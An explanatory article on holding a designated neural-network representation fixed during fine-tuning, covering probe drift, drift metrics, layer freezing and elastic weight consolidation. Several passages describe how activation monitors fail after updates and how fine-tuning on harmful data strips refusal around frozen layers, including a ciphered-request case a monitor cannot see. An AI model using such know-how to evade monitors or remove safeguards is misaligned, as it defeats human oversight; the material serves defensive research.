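# Protecting a chosen internal representation while a neural network keeps learning

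## What it means to hold one representation fixed while the rest learns

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which multiplies a list of numbers by adjustable weights and passes the result to the next layer. The intermediate lists are the network's *activations*. They vary with the input, while the weights change only during training. Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. For example, the activation for a harmful request lies further along a certain direction than the activation for a harmless one.

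Once somebody has found such a direction, other components, called *read-outs*, can depend on it, but they work only while the concept keeps that direction. The simplest read-out is a linear probe, a fixed vector whose dot product with the activation gives a single score. Engineers use such probes to monitor language models. A later layer of the same network is also a read-out, and so is a value function that scores situations for an agent.

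Developers usually *fine-tune* a finished network, which means training it further on a narrower body of data. Each update changes the weights, which generally changes the activations too. The problem is to choose one internal representation in advance, the *designated representation*, and keep it fixed while the rest of the network continues to learn.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often probes fail when a model is updated without protecting the representations they read. Duan trained probes on two open language models to detect, among other things, harmful requests and personal information, froze the probes, and then updated the models in twelve ordinary ways. Duan scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Quantization, which stores the same weights at lower precision,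 lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small matrix added to frozen weights, did so in 43% to 54%. When Duan fitted new probes to the updated activations in 42 cases, they recovered a median 98% of the lost AUC, because the models still mostly represented the concepts, but in directions that the old probes no longer matched.

Holding one representation fixed while the rest of a network learns is related to the older problem of catastrophic forgetting, which *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) defines as the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier knowledge rapidly and drastically when they learn something new. McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989 and called it "catastrophic" because the loss was so much worse than in people. Freezing all the weights always prevents forgetting, but the network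 then learns nothing, so there is a trade-off between keeping earlier knowledge (*stability*) and being able to learn from further training (*plasticity*).

Protecting a single representation is less strict than preventing forgetting in one respect, because the network may lose other abilities, but stricter in another, because an ability can survive while its representation moves. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that this happens in animals, whose individual neurons change their responses over days and weeks while behaviour stays stable. In that paper, "representational drift" refers only to changes that leave performance stable. Work on monitoring uses *drift* more broadly, for any change in the representation of the same inputs between two points in training. The broader sense is the useful one for a read-out,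 because a read-out can fail whether or not the network's performance holds.

### A rotation in two dimensions

In the smallest example, the input is a pair of numbers $x = (x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ indicates whether the designated concept is present and $x_2$ indicates whether something unrelated is present. A layer computes $h = Wx$, and $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so $h = x$ at first. The read-out is $r = v \cdot h$ with $v = (1, 0)$. It correctly returns 1 for the input $(1, 0)$ and 0 for the input $(0, 1)$.

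Training then turns $W$ into

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(1, 0)$ now produces $h = (0.6, -0.8)$, and the fixed read-out falls from 1 to 0.6. The unrelated input $(0, 1)$ produces $h = (0.8, 0.6)$ and a score of 0.8, so a monitor with its threshold at 0.7 would flag this input and miss the first. A read-out refitted to $(0.6, -0.8)$ returns $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$ for the first input and $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$ for the second. The new $W$ is a rotation, so it changed only the concept's location and kept all the information about it.

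Training can rotate a representation mostly because nothing in the training objective forbids it. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by the inverse, leaves the network's output unchanged. Later layers can compensate for a rotation because they train along with the activations, but a probe outside the training loop doesn't adjust.

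Drift in real networks involves more than rotation. Dingeto (2026) found in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that probes on a model in training fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further steps. A linear map plus a constant shift, fitted on pairs of old and new activations without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases tested. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, and full recovery also needed some stretching and shearing along roughly 16 to 64 dimensions.

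### Four things one might hold fixed

"Keep the representation fixed" can mean fixing the weights, the activations on a stored set of *reference inputs*, the read-out's output, or what the concept refers to in the world. People conflate these, but fixing one guarantees that the next stays fixed only under conditions that are rarely met.

Freezing every weight upstream of the designated representation guarantees that identical inputs give identical activations. Weaker constraints don't guarantee this. If only $W$ is frozen in the example, an earlier layer can still change the $x$ that reaches it. Keeping all the weights *close* to their old values helps on average. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) constrains the dominant directions of the pretrained weight matrices, and on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model this kept the average activations nearer to the original than ordinary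 fine-tuning did. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned image model gave representations with a similarity of 0.83 to the original, against 0.67 for averaging the two models' representations. But distance in weights is a poor proxy for distance in activations. In the example, the second column of $W$ can change freely without affecting $h$ for the input $(1, 0)$, while any change to the first column changes $h$ by the same amount.

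Holding activations fixed on reference inputs constrains the representation directly, but only at those inputs. Suppose the only reference input is $(1, 0)$, which fixes the first column of $W$ and leaves the second free to change. If training changes the second column to $(1, 1)$, the reference activation stays the same, but the read-out now returns 1 for the unrelated input $(0, 1)$. More varied reference inputs leave less of the representation unconstrained, but in a deep nonlinear network no finite set constrains it everywhere. If the read-out is a trainable layer, its value can also change even when the activations do not.

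Users of the representation care about the read-out value, and holding it fixed constrains the network less than holding the activations fixed. With $v = (1, 0)$, for example, the second coordinate of $h$ can change freely. This freedom helps the network learn, but it also leaves a different read-out of the same concept unprotected. Replay, which mixes old examples into new training, constrains the network even less because it restricts only the final answers and lets the internal activations change.

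Holding a representation fixed does not settle what it represents. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show this without any training in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fitted a "factuality" direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B model from generic yes/no questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. They included prompts that told the model to answer everything backwards, so that the direction would track truth rather than the expected reply. Then they replayed a scripted conversation about machine consciousness and tested the direction again. It still separated true from false answers to generic questions, but for questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", the false answers were now on the "factual" side.

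So even when every weight is frozen and a fixed read-out behaves well on generic inputs, the direction can still classify the relevant cases backwards. Anyone who had used the generic questions as reference inputs would not have noticed the problem. A monitor that relies on the direction would misjudge those cases, and an agent whose goal refers to a learned concept could end up pursuing something else under the same internal label.

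### How a feature is lost

Duan's refitted probes suggest that concepts mostly move and seldom vanish. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, work out at the level of single features when each happens. A *feature* is a pattern in the data that a layer encodes, and its feature vector $\phi_i$ gives the direction and strength of the encoding. In the two-dimensional example the feature vectors are the columns of $W$. A network can hold more features than it has dimensions by letting their vectors overlap, at the price of some noise whenever anything reads them. The price shows up in a feature's *allocated capacity*,

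$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2},$$

which is 1 when the feature shares its direction with no other and falls as others crowd in.

Training can rotate a feature vector or rescale it. If all of $W$ rotates together, its two columns stay perpendicular and both capacities remain 1. The only damage is *readout misalignment*, which a new read-out repairs. If only the first column turns, to $(0.6, -0.8)$, while the second stays at $(0, 1)$, the two vectors *overlap* and each capacity drops to 0.61. If the first vector also shrinks to half its length (*fading*), its capacity falls to 0.28 while the second's rises to 0.86. Even then, the read-out $(10/3, 0)$ returns exactly 1 for the shrunken first feature and 0 for the second, although it more than triples any noise in the first coordinate. Masip and colleagues treat lost capacity as damage that later layers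 cannot repair, which is too strong for two features in two dimensions. The claim has more force when a layer holds more features than dimensions, because then no set of linear read-outs can separate them all exactly.

To see which of these to expect, Masip and colleagues analyse a model simple enough to solve. The features are given, each has a vector, and a probe $w$ reads the layer to predict a label. When the model trains on a new task, the expected change in feature $i$ at each step is

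$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \phi_i] = -\eta \Big( \sum_j \gamma_j \Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i \Big)\, w .$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\gamma_j = w \cdot \phi_j$ measures how strongly the new probe relies on feature $j$, $\Sigma_{ij}$ measures how much features $i$ and $j$ are active together in the new data, and $\beta_i$ measures how well feature $i$ predicts the new label. The bracket amounts to the average prediction error on inputs where feature $i$ is active. The feature vector moves along $w$ in proportion to that error.

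An old feature is safest when the new task never activates it, because both terms in the bracket are then zero and the feature vector does not change. The worst case in the analysis is a feature that is active in the new data alongside features the new probe relies on, but that predicts the opposite of what it used to. By the formula, the response of a fixed read-out $v$ to feature $i$ changes in proportion to $v \cdot w$, so a new task whose probe is perpendicular to $v$ does not change that response. But real networks have many readers, and $p$ probes in an $m$-dimensional layer can leave as few as $m - p$ dimensions perpendicular to all of them.

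In simulations that support most of this, Masip and colleagues packed 80 features into 20 dimensions and trained on five tasks in sequence. Tasks with separate features caused almost no forgetting. When tasks shared all their features, old tasks lost 33% of their score if the new tasks reversed the features' roles, and slightly more, 36%, if the features were irrelevant to the new tasks. Even when the roles were identical, old tasks lost 21%, although a newly trained probe lost almost nothing. The shared features had grown stronger, so the old probes, which were calibrated to weaker ones, no longer read them accurately.

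A concept that later training never uses is safer than one it does use, but it can still degrade. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, makes unused features fade even when no gradient acts on them. And when the encoder had extra layers, tasks interfered with each other even if they used separate features.

A real network's features aren't known in advance, so researchers usually estimate them with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a separately trained model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for a single concept. The directions are only estimates, because two runs with different random seeds can yield different dictionaries, and one concept can split across several entries. Masip and colleagues used a variant, the crosscoder, that learns one shared dictionary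 for several checkpoints of a network and gives each entry a separate vector per checkpoint, which lets researchers follow a feature through training.

The researchers applied their analysis to a small, six-layer vision transformer that learned CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs, as five tasks of two classes each: dogs and trucks, then cats and cars, and so on. With a separate output head for each task, accuracy on old tasks fell mainly because the important features faded, while overlap stayed roughly constant. The researchers then rebuilt the old heads from the current feature vectors, which should have corrected any misalignment, but only the first task recovered. With one head for all ten classes, there was less fading and more overlap.

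Many of the crosscoder features that mattered most for telling dogs from trucks seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt or grass, and they continued to do so through all five tasks. Protecting these features perfectly would therefore have preserved background detectors.

The vision transformer result seems to contradict Duan, whose refitted probes recovered nearly everything, but the two experiments differed in both testing and training. The transformer's heads were rebuilt without training on labels, which is a weaker test than refitting, so they may have missed information that survived. The training also differed a great deal. Duan made light changes to large pretrained models, while the transformer went through five unrelated tasks, with 100 passes over the data for each.

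In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think the amount of training matters. They trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on a version with some rules deleted. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules. But they still represented a deleted rule just like its surviving synonyms, and could use it in context to predict what came next, for orders of magnitude more steps before the representation broke down.

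The time this took grew with the inverse square of the learning rate, as expected for a random walk. In a random walk, $t$ steps of size $\eta$ cover a distance of about $\eta\sqrt{t}$, so reaching a given distance takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Weight decay sped up the loss of the representation, and an explicit pull toward the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it. Transformers trained on bilingual text and then fine-tuned on one language showed a similar gap between the two timescales. If this carries over to large models, a representation may look intact after a brief fine-tune only because the fine-tune was brief, so passing a brief test is weak evidence that a protection method works.

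### Measuring drift

Three measures of drift recur in this literature, and they disagree in instructive ways. *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. One can apply it to the activations of the same input before and after training, or to the directions of two probes fitted at the two times. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares whole sets of activations. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the old and new activations, one row per reference input, with each column shifted to have mean zero. The linear version that Kornblith and colleagues define is

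$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1 and by design ignores rotations and uniform rescaling, because Kornblith and colleagues wanted to compare networks trained from different starting points, whose coordinates have no reason to match. The *change in read-out value* is just the new score minus the old one, with the read-out held fixed.

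The table applies them to four possible changes in the two-dimensional example. CKA uses the four reference inputs $(\pm 1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 1)$, and the other columns use $(1, 0)$, for which the read-out originally returned 1.

| What training does to $h$ | Cosine, old and new $h$ | CKA | Fixed read-out | Refitted read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotates it, as above | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Halves it | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
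| Erases the concept's coordinate | undefined | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Erases the other coordinate | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

CKA is 0.71 whether training erases the designated concept or erases its neighbour instead. The problem is worse in larger layers. With 1,000 dimensions of equal variance, erasing one lowers CKA only to $\sqrt{999/1000}$, or about 0.9995. A high CKA is therefore weak evidence that any particular representation has survived.

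Cosine similarity between probe directions has a different weakness. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares probes fitted independently before and after reinforcement learning and finds layers where the direction has changed but the new probe predicts as well as the old one did. A low cosine in those layers means an old probe may fail, but it is weak evidence that the concept is gone.

When a read-out is already in use, other measures are a poor substitute for measuring how much its value changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze probes for harmful prompts, along with a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then updated the underlying models. Most of the updates were public releases, such as the instruction-tuned version of a base model. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled or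 fell to half or less. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes' ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones barely changed, with AUC moving by at most 0.0058, and none of the 18 counted as stale by Duan's criteria.

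## Freezing the weights that compute the representation

Freezing part of a network can keep a representation exactly unchanged, as long as the frozen part includes every weight upstream of the representation. This method has no penalty to tune and doesn't require storing reference inputs.

Take a transformer with 32 layers, and let the designated representation be a direction $r$ (of length 1) in the activations after layer 16. A transformer passes a running vector, the *residual stream*, up through its layers, and each layer adds something to it:

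$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{16} = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{16} f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding of the current token, and $f_\ell$ stands for everything layer $\ell$ computes, including what it reads from earlier tokens. To keep $h_{16}$ fixed, a developer must freeze the embedding table and layers 1 to 16. Freezing only layers 10 to 16 would not be enough, because $h_9$ could still change, so $h_{16}$ could too. The optimiser must not update the frozen weights at all, even through weight decay. The other 16 layers can then keep learning without changing $h_{16}$ for any text.

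This is all that a probe reading $h_{16}$ needs. A behaviour that depends on $r$ needs more, because the model's output comes from the end of the stream:

$$r \cdot h_{32} = r \cdot h_{16} + \sum_{\ell=17}^{32} r \cdot f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

Suppose that $r \cdot h_{16}$ is 5 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and that the model refuses when the component along $r$ is large. Layer 20 can learn to add $-(r \cdot h_{19})\,r$, which erases the component, so every layer above it receives a component of 0 for both kinds of request. Alternatively, the later layers can learn input weights that give zero when multiplied by $r$, so the component no longer affects what they compute. In both cases, a probe at layer 16 still returns 5 for a harmful request, but the model complies with it.

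### A frozen column for every task

An early design made exact freezing part of the architecture. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, trained one network, or *column*, on a first task and froze it. For the second task they added a new column with random weights, and so on. Layer $i$ of column $k$, with activations $a_{k,i}$, reads the previous layer of its own column and, through *lateral connections*, the previous layer of every older column:

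$$a_{k,i} = f\Big( \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} U_{kj,i}\, a_{j,i-1} + W_{k,i}\, a_{k,i-1} \Big).$$

Training on task $k$ changes only the new column's weights $W_{k,i}$ and its lateral weights $U_{kj,i}$. The old columns receive nothing from the new one, so they compute the same functions as before and forgetting is impossible. But someone has to identify the current task to select the right column.

The network also grows quickly. With $K$ columns there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs to connect, which is 45 pairs for 10 tasks and 190 for 20. Roboticists still use the design and face this problem. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) replaces each lateral matrix of $d^2$ weights with a low-rank version of $2rd$ weights, where $r$ is now the rank. For a layer of width 1,000 and rank 8, this reduces each connection from a million weights to 16,000,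 but the number of connections still grows with the square of the number of tasks.

Rusu and colleagues tested progressive networks on video games. They scored each network by how much reward it collected during training, with 100% for a network trained on the target game from scratch. When they took a network trained on one game, froze its features and retrained only the output layer on another, the average score was 35% on variants of Pong and 41% on other Atari games. Fine-tuning the whole network gave 181% and 133%. Two-column progressive networks, which had the same kind of frozen features plus a trainable column beside them, reached 209% and 132%. In these tests, frozen features transferred well when the network could also learn new ones. When the game switched from ordinary Pong to Pong with visual noise, the new column relearned some low-level visual features, probably because the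 old filters could not handle the noise.

### Freezing the bottom layers of a language model

Adding a whole network for each task is impractical for large language models, so researchers have tried freezing only some of the existing layers. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed argument for this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They first asked whether a model that fails an old task has lost the knowledge needed for it.

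They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer, so that they controlled exactly which facts the model could learn. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people and then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people (Task 0). Task 1 was to answer questions about 20,000 people absent from its earlier training data. Within the first 150 steps of training on Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

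To test whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions and tested them on the other half. A model that had lost the facts about the people in the second half could not relearn them from the first. Yet accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the final one. The researchers therefore call the forgetting "spurious". They argue that the early steps destroy *task alignment*, the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of task, but leave the knowledge largely intact. This fits the two timescales of forgetting that Luo and colleagues found.

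The weights offered a clue about where this happens. The first 150 steps changed them in nearly the same subspace that learning Task 0 had used, as if undoing it. Later steps moved the bottom layers in nearly perpendicular directions. For a single linear layer $Y = WX$, Zheng and colleagues model such an update as a change $\Delta W$ with $W^\top \Delta W = 0$. Then

$$Y^\top (\Delta W X) = X^\top W^\top \Delta W X = 0,$$

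so the change in the output is perpendicular to everything the layer produced before, and the old content survives underneath. The assumption cannot hold exactly for a square matrix of full rank, because then only $\Delta W = 0$ satisfies it. In a simplified stack of linear layers, small shifts of this kind accumulate from the bottom up, and the bound on the total shift grows with the number of layers that change. That suggests freezing the bottom ones.

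On the invented biographies, ordinary fine-tuning left 11% accuracy on Task 0. Freezing the input embeddings and the bottom seven layers, and stopping once the model had learned Task 1, left 44%. No other method without stored data kept more than 23% while still learning Task 1 to 99%. Mixing in a fifth of the old data kept 77%. Freezing therefore helped a great deal but preserved less than half of the Task 0 ability, which a single pass of retraining could almost fully restore. Freezing more layers also slowed the learning of Task 1.

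Zheng and colleagues then tried four more realistic settings. The last column of the table shows the results when they trained the whole model on the first task and froze layers only from the second task on.

| Setting and score | No freezing | Bottom 3 layers | Bottom 6 layers | Bottom 2, after first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety after 10 examples of an obedient persona: jailbreak rate (lower is better) | 99.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% | not tested |
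| Eight instruction-following tasks in sequence: test score | 47.4% | 53.2% | 51.9% | 48.8% |
| Ten rounds of edits to facts: success rate | 62.5% | 53.8% | 51.5% | 70.7% |
| Ten batches of new concepts: accuracy on trained questions | 36.0% | 33.7% | 30.3% | 42.2% |

Freezing from the start helped in the first two settings, where the models already knew the format of the task and had little to learn. In the other two, where the models had to learn new facts in an unfamiliar format, freezing three or six layers from the start was worse than freezing none. A rule for how many layers to freeze would therefore have to depend on how much the model still needs to learn, which is hard to know in advance.

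These scores measure abilities, so they don't show what happened to any particular representation. Freezing the bottom six layers of a 32-layer model guarantees that the output of layer 6 stays the same for a given input, but activations in later layers can still change. The safety figure is striking, but it comes from training on only ten examples, none of which contained harmful requests, and Zheng and colleagues caution that they do not offer freezing as a defence against jailbreaks.

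### Freezing the parts that matter for refusal

If freezing prevents so much learning, an obvious remedy is to freeze only the weights that the chosen representation or behaviour depends on. The main test case has been refusal in chat models. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for such weights in Llama 2 chat models. They scored each weight by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They computed separate scores for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that scored high on the first but not the second. Deleting these weights, about 3% of the total, raised the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, from 0 to over 90%,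 while the model stayed fairly competent at other tasks.

Freezing the safety-critical weights protected refusal far less than deleting them damaged it. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on harmless instructions, which are enough to weaken refusal. After fine-tuning on 50 examples, attack success was 91% with nothing frozen, 91% with the top-ranked 48% of all weights frozen, and 85% with 67% frozen. Freezing made much difference only with ten examples, where the largest setting lowered attack success from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways around the frozen weights. Their score also identifies only the weights that refusal currently depends on, not the other weights that could cancel the effect of those weights.

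A coarser approach, SPPFT (safely partial-parameter fine-tuning), freezes a contiguous band of middle layers identified as important for recognising malicious requests. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the band covers layers 6 to 14. The layers below the band stay trainable, so SPPFT does not meet the upstream condition either.

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tested SPPFT as a baseline for their own method, which constrains the refusal direction itself. They fine-tuned LLaMA2 with LoRA for ten passes over a mixture of reasoning problems and general dialogue, and separately on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before this training, attacks succeeded 6.1% of the time, and the model's accuracy was 41.6% on the reasoning problems and 21.8% on GSM8K.

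| Training data | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, SPPFT | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, SPPFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and dialogue | 61.2% | 47.4% | 66.0% | 59.6% |
| The same plus 100 harmful samples | 67.1% | 76.2% | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| GSM8K | 51.4% | 49.0% | 32.2% | 26.4% |

On the first data set, SPPFT prevented a quarter of the rise in attack success and lost about a quarter of the gain in accuracy. On GSM8K, it prevented only a twentieth of the rise and lost more than half of the gain. When the data contained harmful samples, the model was less safe and less capable with SPPFT than with no protection. Du and colleagues left out sparse weight freezing because earlier work had found it ineffective.

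### How training gets around the frozen part

None of these tests met the upstream condition, so freezing the wrong weights could explain their failures. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) rules out that explanation. The study froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and trained LoRA adapters in the remaining 14 on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The activations up to layer 17 stayed bit-for-bit identical to the original model's. The model refused 92% to 96% of harmful requests before this attack and 0% to 1% afterwards, the same as when the attack could change every layer. Five other models, each frozen to a depth chosen for it, also ended up refusing almost nothing.

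To locate the damage, Lee and colleagues ran the original and attacked models on the same text and replaced the attacked model's activations at one layer with the original's. After an unrestricted attack, doing this at layer 15 restored refusal. After an attack with layers 0 to 17 frozen, it had almost no effect at layers 18, 21 or 24, and refusal returned only at layer 27 or 28. The damage had moved into the layers that were still trainable. In four of the six models, an attack that could train only the top layer still reduced refusal to 13% or less. The other two, both OLMo models, still refused 66% to 73% and 90% to 96% of requests.

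A toy calculation shows why the later layers adapt so easily. Let a frozen layer output $h = 5$ for a harmful request, and let a trainable weight $a = 1$ turn this into a refusal score $y = ah$. The new training data have a target score of 0, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}y^2$. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $yh$, so a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the score by $1 - \eta h^2$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the score falls by a quarter at every step, from 5 to below 0.3 after ten steps. Freezing $h$ does not slow this decline, and a larger $h$ would speed it up, since the score falls by a fraction $\eta h^2$ at each step. A strong, stable representation gives the next layer a reliable signal, which that layer can learn to use for the opposite behavior.

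The attack mostly removed the models' use of the representation rather than the representation itself. Even when the attack could change every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the original model still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.997. Models without any safety training separated the two kinds of request almost as well as those with it. A model can evidently represent a request as harmful without refusing it, and freezing the lower layers protects only the representation.

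Freezing did have some benefits. Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, rated fewer of the restricted models' answers unsafe. Many of these answers repeated the request and then remarked that it was illegal, which the researchers' pattern-matching did not count as a refusal. Freezing also worked when there was little harmful data. The frozen Llama model still refused over 90% of requests after training on five harmful examples and remained robust at ten, but its refusals had collapsed by 25. In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues mixed five harmful examples into 95 ordinary ones. The frozen model learned most of the ordinary task and still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with 0% to 10% without freezing. With 15 harmful examples, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing might therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contain a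 few harmful examples, but it does not protect against someone who can add more.

The same researchers retested the bands of layers published for SPPFT on four models, using harmful training data. Refusal rates ended between 0% and 19%, and freezing an equally wide band elsewhere preserved about as much refusal. The original evaluation used backdoor and ordinary instruction data, so both results can be right.

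Choosing the weights better might still work if safety occupied a separable part of the network. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, give reasons to doubt that it does. They extracted the leading directions of the difference in weights between a base model and its safety-trained version. Then they fine-tuned models on mathematics or on harmful data, and kept only the part of each update that lay along these directions. Keeping the leading directions made both the mathematical and the harmful training more effective than keeping random ones. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, removing the leading directions from the update reduced harmfulness no faster than removing random ones, and it lowered accuracy in mathematics more. They concluded that changes to the weights along these directions have large effects in general, not specifically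 on safety.

This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that removing a small set of weights hurts safety much more than usefulness. Those weights may be necessary for safe behaviour, but protecting them isn't enough if training changes other weights that the behaviour also depends on. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, so a more complicated separation remains possible.

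### What the frozen part cannot learn

A frozen representation also keeps the limitations it had when it was frozen. In a progressive network, an old column cannot use anything a newer column learns, even if it would help with the old task. Similarly, suppose that after the freeze, layers 17 to 32 of the 32-layer transformer learn to read requests written in a new cipher. The first 16 layers still process ciphered text as they did before, so if the direction for harmful requests did not respond to such text then, it does not respond now. What the upper layers have learned can affect layer 16 only through text the model writes. If the model writes out the deciphered request, those words become new input and the direction can respond to them, but if it answers without writing the request out, a monitor at layer 16 has nothing to detect.

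A little evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that freezing can lower a model's eventual performance, although the frozen component was a different one. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Such training can collapse when the router's choices become unstable. Verma compared two remedies, freezing the router after a warm-up and adding random noise ("jitter") to its choices. Both prevented collapse, but at the same training step the model scored 0.555 on validation problems with the frozen router and 0.650 with jitter.

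Verma links the gap to the residual stream, whose average shifted back toward the base model under freezing and away from it under jitter, but describes this evidence as correlational. The correlation is also inconsistent, because the shift under jitter later changed sign while validation scores stayed high. The experiment did not hold any representation fixed, since only the router's weights were frozen and the activations reaching it could still change. It does illustrate that a run can look stable and still produce a less capable model.

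## Elastic weight consolidation: penalties on important weights

Freezing leaves each weight either fixed or completely free. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead lets every weight move during later training, but a penalty pulls each one back toward its old value like a spring. The stiffness of each spring is the *importance weight*, an estimate of how much the old task depends on that weight. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They modelled it on findings that mice keep a learned skill because the synapses behind it become less changeable.

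### The first experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and made each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image with one fixed random permutation. Every permutation is equally hard for a fully connected network to learn, but each requires different weights near the input. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three permutations in turn, without returning to earlier data. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first task dropped once training on the second began. An equally strong penalty on every weight reduced the forgetting but prevented the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task well and remained accurate on the first.

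Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments in a paper with the same title. They confirmed that EWC reduces forgetting and slightly worsens performance on later tasks, but they did not fully match the original accuracy. Over ten permuted tasks, EWC clearly beat ordinary training only on the first task. They had to guess some settings that the original paper left out, such as whether the network used batch normalization.

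Kirkpatrick and colleagues then tested EWC on Atari video games. Each run used ten games, drawn from 19 that a standard agent could learn to play at human level. The agent trained on the games in random order and returned to each several times. The researchers scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never played more than one game well at a time. With EWC, the agent learned several games, but its total was lower than that of ten separately trained networks. Other parts of the agent's design also helped, including a network about four times the usual size and, for each game, a few reserved weights and a separate short-term memory. The penalty for a game started only after 20 million frames of play, so EWC protected skills that the agent had already practised at length.

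### Deriving the penalty

The derivation treats the weights $\theta$ as unknown quantities about which data provide evidence. Suppose a network has learned task A from data $D_A$ and now receives data $D_B$ for task B. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary training loss on B with its sign reversed. The second is the *posterior* after task A, meaning the probability of each setting of the weights given A's data, and it serves as the *prior* for B. If we could store this function exactly, we could discard A's data.

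Storing it exactly is impossible for a large network, so EWC uses the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian around its peak. Training on A ended at weights $\theta^*$, where $-\log p(\theta \mid D_A)$ has a minimum and its slope is zero. The first term of its Taylor expansion that depends on $\theta$ is therefore quadratic:

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} (\theta - \theta^*)^\top H (\theta - \theta^*) + \text{constant}.$$

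The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives, which measure how sharply the loss curves upward in each direction. They are expensive to compute. But if the network predicts A's data almost perfectly, as Huszár (2017) explains in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, $H$ is close to $N_A F$, where $N_A$ is the number of examples and $F$ is the *Fisher information matrix*. Its diagonal entries are

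$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)} \left[ \left( \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2 \right]_{\theta = \theta^*}.$$

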